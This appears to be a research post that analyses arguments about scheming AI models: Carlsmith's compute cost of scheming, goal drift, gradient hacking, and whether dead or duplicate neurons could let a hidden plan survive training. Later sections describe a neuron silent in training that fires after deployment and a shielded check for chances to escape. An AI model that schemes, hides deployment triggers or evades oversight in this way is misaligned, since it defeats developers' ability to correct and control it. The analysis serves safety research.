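Carlsmith roughly estimates that scheming would use about 0.1% of the computation a network could have spent on earning reward. He assumes that the network can perform just under 10,000 steps in sequence on each input and needs at least ten of them to decide that it should perform well. Scheming could also let the network have a simpler goal, but he estimates that this would save at most a millionth of its parameters, or 0.0001%.

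On these numbers, the share of computation the extra reasoning uses is a thousand times the share of parameters the simpler goal saves. Whether that outweighs the saving depends on how much each affects training. Carlsmith calls the estimate hazy. He points out that it may not apply if a model can do the extra reasoning in parallel with useful work, or can store its decision instead of making it again on every input.

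He concludes that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning probably outweighs the benefit of the simpler goal, but that both effects may be too small to matter. Whether they matter depends on what he calls slack, which is how far training falls short of optimising hard enough to respond to such small differences. For example, how early developers stop training could easily have a larger effect.

Carlsmith doesn't mention dead or duplicate neurons in this discussion, but they are reasonable evidence of spare capacity. If a network works just as well with almost a third of its neurons silent, it seems unlikely that 0.1% of its computation matters much. But dead neurons are spare width within a layer, and his estimate concerns steps in sequence. A network could have thousands of spare neurons in every layer and still need all its layers for a difficult problem.

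Spare width would matter more if the extra reasoning for scheming ran in parallel with useful work. But gradient descent can't build that reasoning in dead neurons, because they get no gradient, which is also why they stay idle. Active neurons that contribute little would be a more plausible place for it.

### Could a scheming model's goal drift?

Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* contains a closer parallel to idle capacity. It considers a model that performs well in training because it wants to escape and make paperclips. A model that wanted to make staples instead could perform just as well for the same kind of reason. Once the model is scheming, the choice between paperclips and staples no longer affects its reward, so training might change one goal into the other. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with this point.

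Outgoing weights of exact copies behave similarly. Two copies with outgoing weights of 0.7 and −0.2 have the same effect as two with weights of 0.25 each, because both pairs sum to 0.5. Once the network makes no errors, the loss gradient doesn't change the split, but weight decay still can. Likewise, Carlsmith suggests that regularisation, which includes weight decay, could influence the content of the goal.

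The parallel is only partial, because a goal would guide active reasoning and might share neurons with the model's skills. Carlsmith argues that if goals and skills are hard to separate, training that improves the skills may change the goals too. He imagines an altruist who stacks bricks for a million years while a machine adjusts his brain to make him better at it. The altruist might well come to love stacking bricks. We can't learn from exact copies how separable a model's goals and skills would be.

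### Does training remove whatever doesn't help?

*AI pause will likely backfire* argues that gradient descent would almost surely make a secret plan to kill someone less likely, because it strongly favours the simplest solution that performs well and such a plan doesn't help the model get better feedback. But a dead neuron doesn't help either, and gradient descent leaves it in place. The argument holds only if the plan reduces performance, or if some preference for simpler networks acts on computation that doesn't improve performance.

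Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose make a similar claim in an essay quoted in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. They say that the circuitry for a secret murder plot could be "dismantled and reconfigured into circuits that directly improve performance". Dead neurons and exact copies are good counterexamples to the claim that gradient descent always reuses capacity that could do something better. But they are weak counterexamples to the claim about plotting, because the plotting circuitry would be active, and gradient descent could alter it if a small change would improve performance.

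*Thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* replies that a person can have a secret desire for years without the brain overwriting it, an argument that doesn't involve idle neurons. It tentatively suggests that this is because the brain mostly adjusts desires through temporal-difference learning, which updates earlier predictions to match later ones and is cruder than gradient descent. The reply therefore applies mainly to future AI that learns more like a brain, and leaves open what would happen in language models.

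*Gradient hacking extremely difficult* (2023) gives a more detailed argument. In gradient hacking, part of a network steers the network's training to serve its own goal. If one circuit causes another to give wrong answers, gradient descent changes the first circuit, its inputs, its connection to the second circuit and the second circuit itself, all at once. The prospect of a lower loss later also can't offset the harm the first circuit does now, because gradient descent uses only the current slope of the loss.

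This is a good argument against circuits that make the output worse. But the post's claim that gradient descent "leaves no slack" is too strong. Gradient descent only follows the steepest slope from the current weights, so it leaves a dead neuron silent even when a different bias would greatly reduce the network's errors.

The post accepts that a gradient hacker could survive a whole training run where the loss is extremely flat. It suggests that better preconditioning, which rescales the gradient by different amounts in different directions, would solve this. Rescaling can enlarge a small gradient, but it can't revive a dead neuron, whose gradient is zero. Muon also rescales the gradient this way, and it left some neurons with almost no updates.

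According to the post, genetic algorithms are easier to exploit than gradient descent because they accept any change that lowers the loss, even if it isn't the best local change. But a genetic algorithm has an advantage with dead neurons, because a random mutation could raise a neuron's bias enough to make it fire, and the algorithm could keep the change if the loss fell.

*Interpreting the Learning of Deceit* also argues that gradient hacking is extremely hard in pretraining. It says that training equally strengthens or weakens every part of a network that affects a behaviour. The updates aren't equal, since they depend on activations and other weights, as the earlier examples show. But the broader point holds for parts that affect the output during training. Dead neurons don't affect it, so the claim doesn't apply to them. *Gradient hacking extremely difficult* doesn't mention dead or duplicate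 neurons, and the arguments about hidden plans in the other essays don't rely on them either.

### Could a silent neuron be part of a scheme?

*Training trace priors and speed priors* comes closest to connecting silent units with scheming. It considers circuits of logic gates and a rule that penalises any gate whose output never changes during training. In the simplest case, a decision to turn against the developers would be a gate that outputs False throughout training and True after deployment. The neural equivalent is a ReLU neuron that is dead on the training data but fires on some later input. The loss gradient would neither correct nor remove such a neuron.

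A dead neuron could also protect an active computation. Suppose a circuit checks for an opportunity to escape, and its only route to the output passes through the dead neuron. The neuron blocks the loss gradient, so the gradient can't change the check, but it couldn't have built the check through that route either. The check would have to be left over from earlier in training or come from something useful that the network had learned. Dead neurons therefore show how part of a scheme could survive, but they give no reason to expect one to form.

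A scheming model would also need more than a silent trigger. Its decision to perform well would affect its behaviour throughout training, so the loss gradient could change the reasoning behind that decision. The gradient might not remove that reasoning, and could strengthen it if scheming helped the model earn reward.

*Training Trace Priors* points out that looking for a single silent unit can fail, because a network could perform the check in different places for different inputs, so that no one gate has a constant output. Counting dead neurons has the same weakness. A network without any could still behave in new ways after deployment, because neurons that fired in training can fire in new combinations. So the near absence of dead neurons in the Llama and Qwen layers that Singh and Sajjad checked doesn't rule out hidden behaviour. The many silent neurons in OPT aren't a sign of it either,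 since one oversized update can kill a neuron.
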